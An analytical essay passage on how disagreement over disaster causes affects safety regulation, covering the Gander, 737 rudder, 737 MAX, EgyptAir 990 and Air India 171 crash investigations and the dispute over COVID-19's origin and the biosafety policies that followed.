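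The other four members denied there was any ice on the wings. *Dissenting Opinion* (Bobbitt, Filotas and colleagues, 1988) pointed out that two refuellers had worked right in front of the wing's leading edge and seen none. The only ice anyone reported was a little around a cockpit window. A Boeing 737 that left Gander shortly before the crash descended through similar cloud at St John's within the hour and did not need de-icing.

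The dissenters thought a fire had broken out in flight, possibly after a detonation in a cargo hold, and had disabled several systems. Witnesses on the highway had seen a yellow or orange glow, and one placed it where the right wing joins the fuselage. Handlers in Cairo had loaded the baggage without military supervision, and inspectors had checked only part of it. A group calling itself Islamic Jihad claimed responsibility the next day. The dissenters also considered whether a soldier's souvenir had gone off by accident, because a search of another military charter in 1986 had found a trip flare with a loosened pin.

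Both sides drew on much of the same evidence. One engine was turning more slowly than the other three at impact. The majority could not tell whether it had lost power in flight or had sucked in pieces of tree, while the dissenters considered a loss of power proven because the vanes at the front of the engine were almost unmarked. Many of the dead had inhaled lethal amounts of combustion products. Their death certificates described death as instantaneous, which would mean the fire began before the crash, but consultants re-examined the injuries and concluded that many victims could have lived for up to five minutes afterwards. Bobbitt and colleagues also disputed the majority's computer simulations, arguing that the same program fitted the flight better if the engines began running down just after take-off.

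Better evidence might have settled the dispute. The flight data recorder recorded only five kinds of measurement, and the cockpit microphone was not working. The investigators' staff spent several days examining the wreckage in a hangar. Workers then bulldozed most of it into piles and later threw it away, so nobody could reassemble the fuselage, as American investigators later did with much of TWA 800, to see whether soot ran across the breaks.

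The government asked Willard Estey, a retired Supreme Court judge, to review the board's work. In July 1989 he concluded that the evidence supported neither account and advised against a new investigation. But he applied a standard close to the criminal courts' reasonable doubt, while the majority had claimed only to give the most probable explanation, so he did not show that they were wrong by their own standard. By then, public confidence in the board had collapsed. The board was the only institution that the dispute clearly changed. In 1990 the government replaced it with the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which also investigates accidents on railways, ships and pipelines.

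### The fixes that each account implied

The majority recommended that the transport department run a national campaign to teach pilots what even small amounts of ice can do. They also recommended that it require operators of DC-8s, and of any other types it thought appropriate, to adopt detailed procedures for detecting ice before take-off. The United States had banned taking off with ice on the wings since 1950, and Canadian rules repeated the ban, so the majority had no need to recommend one.

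The dissenters made no recommendations, though their account would most naturally support baggage searches on military charters and better fire protection in cargo holds. The hold they suspected had no alarm or extinguisher, and both sides agreed that two of its side panels were missing. The FAA did not order fire detection and suppression in holds of that kind until 1998, two years after a fire in one killed 110 people on ValuJet 592.

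Other fixes went ahead while the cause was still unsettled. In February 1986, two months after the crash, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board recommended that airlines use passengers' actual weights when a load was likely to be unusual, such as a planeload of soldiers. Regulators carried out the recommendation to the board's satisfaction. In December 1987 the FAA stopped allowing aircraft like the DC-8 to fly with both recorders out of order. Both measures were cheap and made sense whether ice or fire had brought the aircraft down.

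### Whether the quarrel led to Dryden

On 10 March 1989 an Air Ontario Fokker F-28 jet took off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow on its wings. It crashed just past the runway, killing 24 people. People who write about Gander often claim that the dissent delayed changes to de-icing practice until after the Dryden crash.

The dates make this unlikely. The majority signed their report 133 days before Dryden. Estey's review came four months after Dryden, so it can't have delayed any reform before the crash. Even if all nine members had blamed ice, the transport department would have had only those 133 days to organise a campaign and write new procedures. The procedures would have covered DC-8s first, and the F-28 only if the department had chosen to add it.

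The department was slow to act even when there was no dispute. *Final Report* (Moshansky, 1992), by the judge the government appointed to investigate the Dryden crash, describes extensive testimony about a 1981 recommendation that Canada model its design and operating rules on the American ones. A decade later there was little apparent progress. American regulators were also slow to strengthen their rules on icing, even though investigators there had named ice as a cause or factor in repeated take-off crashes since 1968, without a split like the one over Gander. The FAA first required airlines to have approved de-icing programmes in 1992, after a USAir F-28 crashed at LaGuardia Airport in New York and killed 27 people.

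The claim is stronger when applied to the 34 months before the report. As early as May 1988, the dissenters attacked a draft that blamed ice, so the argument inside the board probably held back the recommendations for some of the next five months. If the board had issued them that May, the department would have had ten months, including a summer, to prepare. The board could even have warned pilots about thin ice in early 1986, when it made its recommendation about passenger weights. It is hard to say how much of the 34 months was spent on argument and how much on ordinary laboratory work.

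It is also doubtful that the recommendations would have saved the flight. The captain, George Morwood, was normally cautious about ice. He had waited for de-icing before the first flight that day, and had once returned to the gate for it even though a government inspector remarked that the snow looked dry. At Dryden he asked whether de-icing was available. But the auxiliary engine that could restart the main ones was broken, and the airport had no ground equipment to start them, so he had to keep one running. The manufacturer advised against de-icing with the engines on. The flight was also about an hour late and full of passengers with connections to make.

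Moshansky concluded that Morwood knew snow was building up but expected it to blow off. Neither pilot seems to have realised that very cold fuel in the wings could freeze wet snow to the surface above. Moshansky thought a stricter rule and compulsory training on contaminated wings might well have made them more alert to the danger. This somewhat supports the view that the Gander recommendations mattered, provided that a campaign would have covered this freezing effect and reached Morwood by March. Moshansky gave three other examples of changes that might have prevented the crash: tighter control over dispatching flights, training the two pilots to question decisions together, and encouraging cabin and ground staff to speak up. Two airline captains travelling as passengers had worried about the build-up but told nobody in the crew.

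In a later brief to a parliamentary committee, Moshansky (2017) called the underfunding of the transport department's oversight branch "the root cause of the Dryden crash". Six weeks before the crash, the department's superintendent of air carriers had warned senior managers in writing that the department had too few inspectors to assure the safety of large airlines, and had predicted a major accident. The managers dismissed him as a fear monger. Five months before the crash, auditors had examined Air Ontario without looking at its F-28 programme, although the jet was new to the airline.

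In his brief, Moshansky was asking Parliament for more inspectors, and he chose from many necessary factors the one he wanted it to change. In 1992 he had doubted that any one of the pressures on the crew would have caused an accident alone. Still, a staff shortage explains the lack of action after the Gander report more simply than the dissent does, because an understaffed department would have struggled to carry out even a unanimous recommendation in four months. Giving the dissent more than a small role would require evidence that officials put off the recommendations because four board members had disagreed.

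Moshansky also suggested that quick agreement can be bad for reform. He told the committee that conventional investigators could have blamed the Dryden crash on pilot error and finished within days. His inquiry lasted three years, produced interim reports in December 1989 and December 1990, and included a seven-month study of de-icing at Toronto's main airport. By his account, regulators around the world adopted the study's recommendations.

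### The 737's rudder

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right while approaching Colorado Springs and dived into a park, killing all 25 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in December 1992 that it could not determine the cause. It considered the most likely explanations to be a fault in the controls that roll or turn the aircraft and a violent rotating wind coming off the Rocky Mountains. Preventing a similar crash would require changing the 737 if a fault was responsible, or better forecasting and warnings near mountains if the wind was.

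Regulators acted before the dispute over the cause was settled. In 1992 a United pilot checking his controls on the ground found a fault in the rudder, the panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Tests showed that the rudder's hydraulic valve could move it the wrong way in some conditions. In early 1994 the FAA ordered airlines to test these valves regularly and replace them, but gave them five years to finish.

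On 8 September 1994, USAir 427 rolled left and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. It had just hit turbulence from the wake of the jet ahead. Boeing argued that a startled pilot could have pressed the left rudder pedal and held it down, which would have made training the main remedy. USAir and the pilots' union blamed the valve that controlled the rudder. The flight data recorder did not record the positions of the rudder or pedals, so both accounts fitted the recorded flight path.

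Two events in 1996 helped the investigators. In June, the rudder of an Eastwind Airlines 737 swung on its own near Richmond, Virginia. The crew landed safely and, unlike the pilots in the earlier crashes, could describe what had happened. Later that year, investigators chilled a rudder control valve and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it. The valve contains one slide inside another, so that if one jams, the other should still control the flow. In the test, the outer slide jammed. Boeing's engineers then worked out that the inner slide could travel too far and send fluid to the wrong side, so a pilot pressing the right pedal would get left rudder. A jam like this might leave no mark on the valve, which explains why examining the wreckage had not established the cause.

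In 1997 the FAA ordered a redesigned valve and gave airlines two years to fit it. Boeing was still disputing that a rudder reversal had caused the USAir crash, but the FAA needed to know only that a reversal was possible and could be fatal. The NTSB did not name a reversal as the probable cause of that crash until March 1999, and it did not revise its finding on United 585 until 2001.

The larger fix took longer. In 1999 the NTSB argued that a new valve was not enough and that the rudder needed a properly independent backup. In 2000, after a panel of engineers had found other ways for the system to jam, Boeing agreed to redesign it. In 2002 the FAA gave airlines six years to install the new controls. This fits the earlier calculation, in which lawmakers need more confidence in a causal story when the fix costs more. An order may also achieve little at first. The 1994 directive was already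 in force when USAir 427 crashed, but its deadline was distant and it addressed a related fault rather than the one investigators eventually found.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

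Investigators established most of this within a month, so people mainly argued over which of several agreed factors to call the cause. Those who blamed the pilots noted that the crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS was driving, and landed. They called for pilot training. Those who blamed maintenance pointed to the badly calibrated sensor that mechanics had just fitted, and to the decision to keep the aircraft flying. Critics of the software asked why one sensor could set off such a powerful system, and why Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. They wanted a redesign, and some wanted the fleet grounded until it was ready.

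Despite the dispute, Boeing began preparing a new version of the software within weeks. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The dispute affected the choice of what to do in the meantime. Nine days after the crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor. If competent pilots could do that, as Boeing maintained, the aircraft could keep flying while Boeing's engineers worked on the fix.

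On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed with 157 people aboard after another false sensor reading. Its crew had received the new instructions. They switched off the trim motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, and they appear to have switched the motor on again. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

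Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before either crash had a final report. Indonesia's investigators published their report in October 2019 and listed nine contributing factors, covering the software, the sensor, the maintenance and the crew. Some people had blamed the software and others the pilots, and the FAA addressed both when it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. It required simulator training for pilots and software that compares two sensors.

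Investigators still disagreed about the cause of the Ethiopian Airlines crash after the 737 MAX returned to service. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the bad sensor reading to electrical defects in the aircraft. The NTSB replied that a bird had most likely struck the sensor and that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. French investigators raised similar objections. By then Boeing had changed the software, and neither explanation for the bad reading would have led the FAA to reverse that change.

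### EgyptAir 990

Egypt and the United States never agreed on what caused the crash of EgyptAir 990, a Boeing 767 that dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, shortly after leaving New York, killing 217 people. Egypt had the right to investigate but asked the NTSB to do it. The relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and the nose dropped. He repeated a phrase that means "I rely on God", and somebody shut off fuel to the engines. The captain returned and seems to have pulled on his controls while the relief first officer pushed. In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs, without determining why he made them.

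Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this. It said the phrase was an ordinary prayer and blamed a failure in the controls for the elevators, the tail panels that raise or lower the nose, citing broken rivets in their linkages. The NTSB replied that no failure it had tested would produce the recorded movements.

Here too, the cheap engineering fix went ahead. In August 2000, with the inquiry still open, the FAA ordered regular tests of those rivets on 767s. The American account implied measures that were more awkward for everyone, such as closer checks on pilots' mental health or a rule against leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. In March 2015, days after a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew into a mountain, European regulators recommended such a rule. They relaxed the advice the following year. Egypt's objections can't explain why European regulators had done nothing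 for 15 years, since they could have accepted the NTSB's finding at any time.

### Air India 171

The most recent dispute is also about who cut off the fuel, if anyone did. Air India 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. According to Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026), India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau established in its preliminary report that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart. One pilot asked why the other had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) adds that the investigators had not identified which pilot made which remark or established why the switches moved.

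The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes the two main theories about the cause. Western media first popularised the idea that a pilot moved the switches. Many Indian pilots, some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers think a serious electrical or systems failure is more likely. Pilot action would support mental-health measures or cameras in cockpits, while an electrical or systems failure would support inspections of the 787's electrical systems and perhaps a redesign.

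Physical evidence could still narrow down the possible causes. Investigators sent the engines to the United States, where their condition may show whether they were working properly when the fuel supply stopped. Financial Express reports that the engine-control computers' own memory might show whether the cutoff signal was consistent with someone moving the switches by hand. That would leave the investigators much better placed than those at Gander, who threw away most of the evidence.

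The investigators have repeatedly missed their deadlines. In February 2026 India's Supreme Court gave them three weeks to finish. In July the government promised a sealed draft in the first week of October, and The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the investigators had run four simulation tests at a petitioner's request. There was still no final report on 18 November, 17 months after the crash, when the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was at its "fag end" and the judges adjourned for another two weeks (Saxena, *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe*, 2026).

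The dispute now also concerns the investigators. The captain's father and a safety group want an independent inquiry. Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at 'fag end', Centre tells Supreme Court* reports the government's reply that international rules allow only one investigating authority, which alone has custody of the wreckage and recorders. The government also told the court that other participating states could need 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft. If the report the court could expect in December was only that draft, the final version would not appear until 2027.

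In July 2025 India's aviation regulator ordered airlines to check the locks that keep the fuel switches on several Boeing models from moving by accident. The check took only days and did not require anyone to accept either theory of the cause. The more expensive measures are on hold until the report is published.

### What a second crash settles

| First crash | Official finding | Later crash | Fixes |
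|---|---|---|---|
| Gander, December 1985 | Ice most probable, October 1988 | Dryden, March 1989 | American de-icing programmes, 1992 |
| United 585, March 1991 | Undetermined, December 1992; rudder, 2001 | USAir 427, September 1994 | New valve, 1997; new rudder controls, 2002 |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Nine contributing factors, October 2019 | Ethiopian 302, March 2019 | Pilot instructions, November 2018; grounding, March 2019; new software, November 2020 |
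| EgyptAir 990, October 1999 | First officer's inputs, March 2002; Egypt disagreed | None from the same claimed fault | Rivet tests, 2000 |
| Air India 171, June 2025 | None by 18 November 2026 | None | Switch checks, July 2025 |

In all five cases, regulators ordered safety measures before investigators agreed on a cause, if they ever did. The early measures were mostly inspections, instructions and replacement parts. The expensive measures came later, and in the first three cases only after another crash. Disagreement about the cause therefore seems to delay the expensive part of a specific fix more than the cheap part, though cost alone would explain some of the difference.

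A second similar crash can persuade people that a design is at fault, because it would be unlikely if the first had a one-off cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks the Lion Air crash was equally likely to have come from a design fault or from a chance combination of bad maintenance and a confused crew. The chance of a similar crash within five months is one in ten if the design is at fault and one in a thousand if it isn't. After the second crash, the official's confidence in a design fault should rise from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%. An official who began at 20% should reach about 96%. People who had disagreed would then nearly agree, without learning anything new about the first aircraft. British authorities grounded the Comet in 1954 after a second loss that they couldn't yet explain.

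The same reasoning explains why Dryden did so little to settle the dispute over Gander. Another icing accident somewhere in Canada was about as likely whether ice or a bomb had destroyed the Arrow Air jet, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. It could reasonably have swayed only people who had rejected the majority's account because a few hundredths of an inch of ice seemed too little to bring down an airliner. After Dryden, though, the argument for better de-icing no longer depended on Gander.

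We can't infer from these cases how often a dispute leads to more deaths, because Gander, United 585 and Lion Air are famous partly because another crash followed. Suppose regulators put off an expensive fix after each of 30 crashes with disputed causes, and three of those crashes recur. Someone who studied only those three would conclude that delay always leads to another disaster, when it did so one time in ten. Cases in which a dispute didn't delay the fix are also easy to miss, because when the fix works there is no second crash to write about and the dispute is soon forgotten.

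The selection also omits most crashes with undisputed causes, so it can't show how much the disputes delayed reform. The American icing accidents are the closest comparison here. Investigators agreed about the role of ice for more than two decades, but the stronger rule still didn't come until 1992, seven years after Gander and three after Dryden.

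## The origin of COVID-19 and the rules each account calls for

After the plane crashes, regulators could order inspections and new parts while investigators were still arguing about the cause. Reformers had a harder time with COVID-19. Most of the evidence about where the virus came from is in China, whose government says its part of the search is over. No single regulator has power over the world's wildlife markets and virology laboratories. The stakes are also much higher. By May 2023, countries had reported more than 7 million deaths to the United Nations' World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO estimates that the true toll is at least 20 million.

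The pandemic is a good test of one assumption behind the numbered argument, that people who disagree about a disaster's cause will want different rules.

### A market or a laboratory

The virologists Edward Holmes, Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut and Robert Garry think people caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, from an animal. In their account, the virus evolved in bats, probably passed through another species, and reached people through live wild animals sold at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. Earlier coronaviruses took similar routes. The 2003 SARS virus reached people through civets and possibly raccoon dogs, and the MERS virus through camels.

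Much of the evidence for this account comes from the market. SAGO, a panel of experts that advises the WHO, reviews it in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Many of the December 2019 patients who had no known link to the market lived close to it. Swabs from some stalls contained the virus, and the same stalls held DNA from animals that can catch it. SAGO calls this the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover. Genetic analyses also suggest that the virus entered the human population twice, in slightly different forms, which is easier to explain by a supply of infected animals at the market than by one infected laboratory worker.

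None of this proves that an animal at the market infected anyone, since an infected trader could have left the virus in a stall that also held wild animals. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The authorities closed and disinfected it on 1 January 2020, so many animals were probably gone before anyone could test them. The closest known relatives of the virus, from bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source. SAGO could not tell whether the virus first infected people at the market or whether someone brought it there and the crowds spread it.

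Supporters of a laboratory origin, such as the molecular biologists Alina Chan and Richard Ebright and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, note that the first known cases were in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute held one of the world's largest collections of SARS-like viruses, many of which its staff had gathered from bat caves more than a thousand kilometres away. Supporters also point to the virus's furin cleavage site, a short section of its spike protein that helps it infect human cells. No known close relative of the virus has one. In 2018 an American non-profit organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, asked a US defence research agency to fund a project whose partners included the Wuhan institute and whose plans included putting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency refused, but supporters suspect that somebody did similar work anyway.

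SAGO replies that other coronaviruses have acquired these sites in nature, and that SARS-CoV-2 could have acquired its own by exchanging genetic material with a related virus inside an animal or a person. The panel found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately altered the virus, though it grants that the biological data don't rule this out.

A laboratory accident could also involve a natural virus. Al Jazeera's August 2026 article *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* explains that such a virus could infect a researcher collecting samples or escape from a laboratory studying them. Neither scenario depends on the furin cleavage site or the 2018 proposal, but both require researchers to have encountered the virus or a very close ancestor before the outbreak. In 2023, the US intelligence agencies reported no direct evidence that any laboratory in Wuhan had it.

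Each side has to accept a coincidence. If the virus came from the wildlife trade, the outbreak happened to start in a city with a leading laboratory for that type of virus. If it came from the laboratory, the first known cluster of cases happened to form around a market that sold animals able to carry it.

China's government holds a third account, in which the virus arrived on frozen food from abroad. SAGO found no evidence for this. China nevertheless tested imported frozen food for the virus on a large scale until January 2023, officially to keep new infections out. Because China controls its own ports, it could act on this account without persuading anyone else that it was true.

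### What nobody outside China has seen

SAGO had no access to raw data from any source. The WHO asked China for 508 genetic sequences from patients in January and February 2020, for details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them, and for health and safety records from the city's laboratories. It received none of these. The international team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 did not inspect the laboratories' safety arrangements, and staff at the Wuhan institute assured it verbally that they had followed the right procedures. That July, China rejected a WHO plan for a second round of studies that would have included laboratory audits. In April 2025, China said its work on the origin was finished and suggested investigating laboratories in other countries.

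The refusals make it hard to compare the two accounts fairly. SAGO says the available evidence best supports an animal origin, but much of the evidence that could support a laboratory origin is unavailable. Finding no sign of an accident means little if no independent investigator has been allowed to look. The failure to find an infected animal is similarly weak evidence against an animal origin, because the animals had gone and SAGO has seen no results from the farms that supplied them.

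China's secrecy is weak evidence of a laboratory accident, because officials would probably have been secretive about a market origin too. Koblentz (2024), in *Origins of COVID-19*, notes that Chinese authorities also covered up outbreaks of HIV in the 1990s and SARS in 2002–2003. They would also have had something to hide about the market, since a survey of animals on sale in Wuhan shortly before the pandemic found protected species, traders without legal paperwork and lax enforcement.

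Some of the missing work can still be done. SAGO recommends testing any surviving wastewater and patient blood samples from late 2019, tracing the farms that supplied the market, and interviewing laboratory staff. American intelligence agencies could also have done more. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that favours the laboratory account, quotes an October 2023 memo on what they were doing to fill the main gaps in their knowledge. The entry was "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on the list.

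### Official positions since 2025

SAGO published its assessment on 27 June 2025. It concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. The panel was not unanimous. Its members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, a Brazilian member resigned two weeks before publication, and one of the remaining authors objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was more even-handed than the panel, saying in a statement the same day that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). The news agency IPS (2025) reported wide criticism that the panel had added nothing new.

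American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. According to a memo of 17 January 2025 quoted by Hart, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had joined the Department of Energy and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in considering a research-related incident more likely. The FBI held this view with moderate confidence. The CIA and the Department of Energy held it with low confidence, which in intelligence reports generally means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmented. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought contact with an infected animal more likely, a judgement they had made with low confidence in 2021. The agencies share much of the same incomplete information, so it would be a mistake to treat their judgements as independent.

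The White House has gone further than its agencies. In April 2025 it published a web page, *Lab Leak*, subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". Al Jazeera notes that the page contains no new research and restates the conclusions of a Republican-led House subcommittee from December 2024. The page asserts that all human cases descend from a single introduction, which contradicts the genetic studies that SAGO relied on. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released documents under a title blaming American-funded research in Wuhan.

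People also dispute how the agencies reached their views. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Reporting Blackout on CIA Whistleblower Underlines Why I Don’t Trust Legacy Media*, another partisan newsletter, quotes testimony that the CIA officer James Erdman gave to a Senate committee in May 2026. He said that the agency's scientific analysts had concluded that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and that the agency had hidden their conclusion. If that is true, it bears on the CIA's honesty but adds no evidence about the virus's origin.

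Scientists also disagree about the origin. Holmes, Andersen, Rambaut and Garry argue in *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (The Conversation, 2025) that continuing attention to a laboratory origin is making the next pandemic harder to prevent. Chan thinks the pandemic probably began in a laboratory. The microbiologist David Relman has argued since 2020 that both accounts deserve a proper investigation.

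### Rules that follow from each account

The "laboratory account" covers at least two different events, and they call for different rules.

| Measure | If a market animal infected people | If a researcher caught it collecting samples | If it escaped from a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling and farming susceptible wild animals | Could have prevented it | No effect | No effect |
| Searching wild animals for new viruses | Might have given a warning | Could have caused it | Could have supplied the virus |
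| Safety rules for fieldwork | No effect | Could have prevented it | No effect |
| Stricter laboratory containment | No effect | No effect | Could have prevented it |
| Review of risky experiments | No effect | No effect | Helps only if an experiment produced or spread the virus |
| Faster detection of human outbreaks | Could have limited the harm | Same | Same |

Most rows of the table support the assumption that each proposed cause calls for a different fix. Only the fix in the last row does not depend on the cause. Koblentz makes this point about wastewater testing, which can reveal an outbreak whatever its source.

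In the second row, a measure that protects people on one account endangers them on another. Someone who blames the wildlife trade may want scientists to sample more bats, so that they can recognise a dangerous virus before it spreads. Someone who blames researchers expects this sampling to put more people in contact with bats and bring more unknown viruses into city laboratories. In the warehouse example, a legislator who backed the wrong specific fix could at worst waste money, but here she could make the next disaster more likely.

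This conflict has already ended some programmes. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million project to search for unknown animal viruses abroad, but shut it down in 2023 after critics, including government officials, warned that the work might start an outbreak. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended a network of centres that studied emerging diseases in the countries where they arise, and called the research unsafe for Americans. The NIH's decision removed a measure that supporters of the animal account would favour.

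For surveillance, governments can test farmed animals, market traders and people who work with wildlife, which would give some warning with less risk than collecting live viruses from caves. SAGO recommends much of this. People on both sides could support it, although they would probably still argue about who should keep the samples.

### What governments adopted

| Measure | Adopted | Status |
|---|---|---|
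| China's ban on eating wild land animals | 24 February 2020 | In force, and part of the Wildlife Protection Law since May 2023 |
| China's Biosecurity Law | October 2020 | In force since April 2021 |
| US policy on risky pathogen research | May 2024 | Due to start on 6 May 2025; President Trump ordered its replacement the day before |
| WHO resolution on laboratory safety | May 2024 | Not binding |
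| US executive order on biological research | 5 May 2025 | Replacement policy missed its September 2025 deadline |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | Not in force; annex unfinished |

China's wildlife ban came less than two months after the market closed, so the dispute did not delay it. In January 2020, the head of China's disease control agency publicly blamed wild animals at the market. By late May he was describing the market as a victim, and the government later favoured frozen food as the explanation but kept the ban. A rule can apparently survive a change in the official explanation if the government adopted the rule quickly enough.

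The ban has large exceptions for fur and traditional medicine. Farmers may still raise raccoon dogs for fur, although the species is among the most discussed candidates for the animal that infected people. The cost of a wider ban explains these exceptions better than doubt about the origin does. Fur made up about three-quarters of the value of China's wildlife farming before the pandemic, so the government mostly banned the smaller part of the industry.

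China also tightened its laboratory law while denying that a laboratory was to blame. Legislators had first considered the Biosecurity Law in October 2019, before the outbreak, and the pandemic gave them a reason to hurry. The law does not seem to have ended the practices that worry supporters of the laboratory account. In 2025 scientists at the Wuhan institute reported using a "BSL-2 plus" laboratory, an enhanced version of the second of four safety levels, to grow a newly found bat coronavirus that can enter human cells. SAGO responded that countries should consider putting such viruses in a higher risk group.

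Work on the American policy of May 2024 also began before the dispute. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. In January 2020, when COVID-19 was still spreading mostly in China, its biosecurity advisers were already reviewing the rules that followed the pause. The pandemic interrupted their work. According to Koblentz, the policy they eventually helped to shape expanded the list of agents under oversight from 14 to about 95 and covered all federally funded research. Suspicion of the Wuhan institute probably helped to keep the subject on the agenda, but officials could write the policy without accepting the laboratory account, and there is little sign that they waited for a finding on it.

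The executive order of May 2025 depended much more on one side of the dispute. Trump signed it 17 days after the White House launched its page on the laboratory leak. The order ended federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended such funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The NIH then halted dozens of projects. This fits the earlier objection that a side needs only enough power to win, not its opponents' agreement. Supporters of the laboratory account had won the presidency, and the president controls how agencies award grants.

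Officials had 120 days under the order to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and they missed the deadline in early September 2025. One difficulty is defining dangerous research precisely enough to stop the few experiments that could start a pandemic without blocking ordinary work on vaccines. That difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed that the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

An executive order also does little about privately funded research. Koblentz cites a study that found the private sector conducts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. A later president can also revoke the order. Reformers therefore need Congress to pass a lasting rule that covers everyone.

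Congress has been more willing to investigate the origin of COVID-19 than to legislate in response. In March 2023 it passed, without opposition, a law ordering the intelligence agencies to declassify what they knew about the Wuhan institute. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board to approve or block federal funding of dangerous research, cleared a Senate committee in 2024, but Congress has not passed it. The Preventing Future Pandemics Act, a bipartisan bill against the trade in live wild animals for food, never passed as a separate bill. A broader law on pandemic preparedness partly lapsed in September 2023, and Koblentz was still urging senators to renew it nine months later.

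The last of these measures also stalled, even though preparing for a pandemic makes sense whichever account is right. If the dispute over the origin were the main obstacle, that measure should have done better than the other two. Three measures are too few to prove much, but they suggest that something else was holding up Congress.

The WHO adopted its two measures without endorsing either account of the pandemic's origin. In a 2024 resolution, it asked countries to improve laboratory safety without stating who caused the pandemic, so China could accept it. Under the Pandemic Agreement, countries commit to work on preventing both animal spillover and accidental releases from laboratories. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2024 by a year, mainly because richer and poorer countries disagreed about vaccines, money and technology. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how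 countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. The agreement can't open for signature until they finish the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The dispute may have done more damage to the agreement indirectly. When Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, he cited its handling of the pandemic and its lack of independence from member states. The United States then stayed out of the final negotiations. But Trump had first moved to leave in 2020, and his complaints about money and Chinese influence didn't depend on whether the virus had come from a market.

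### Whether the origin should change the rules

Koblentz told a Senate committee in June 2024 that governments didn't need to resolve the debate before acting, and that waiting for proof would mean "holding ourselves hostage". People already know that viruses jump from animals and that researchers have accidents. The last known cases of smallpox, in 1978, and SARS, in 2004, followed laboratory exposures, and a poorly weakened vaccine or a vaccine trial probably caused the influenza pandemic of 1977.

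His own position shows that someone can support laboratory rules without accepting the laboratory account. He thinks an animal origin is more likely, yet he asked Congress to create an independent agency to oversee dangerous biological research, including privately funded work, and to write safety standards for people who collect samples from wild animals. The French National Academy of Medicine took a similar approach in April 2025. SAGO reached no firm conclusion about the origin but recommended ways to reduce the danger from both sources.

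The writer Scott Alexander made the same case with probabilities in *Against learning from dramatic events*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2024. He imagines someone who gives equal weight to two theories, one in which laboratory leaks have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade and another in which the chance is 10%. This person starts with an overall estimate of about 22%.

Suppose she then learns that COVID-19 was a laboratory leak. A leak is 3.3 times as likely under the first theory as under the second, so her confidence in the first should rise from 50% to about 77%, and her estimate of the risk over the next decade should rise to about 28%. If she learns that it was not a leak, her estimate should fall to about 20%. Alexander argues that a 20% risk justifies strict rules about as well as a 28% risk, so the origin of one pandemic should hardly affect what she does.

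The result depends heavily on her starting point. A second person might be 90% sure that the chance of a pandemic from a leak is only 1% per decade, and give the remaining 10% to the 33% theory.

| Starting view | Estimate before | If COVID-19 was a leak | If it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on "33% per decade", 50% on "10% per decade" | 22% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% on "33% per decade", 90% on "1% per decade" | 4% | 26% | 3% |

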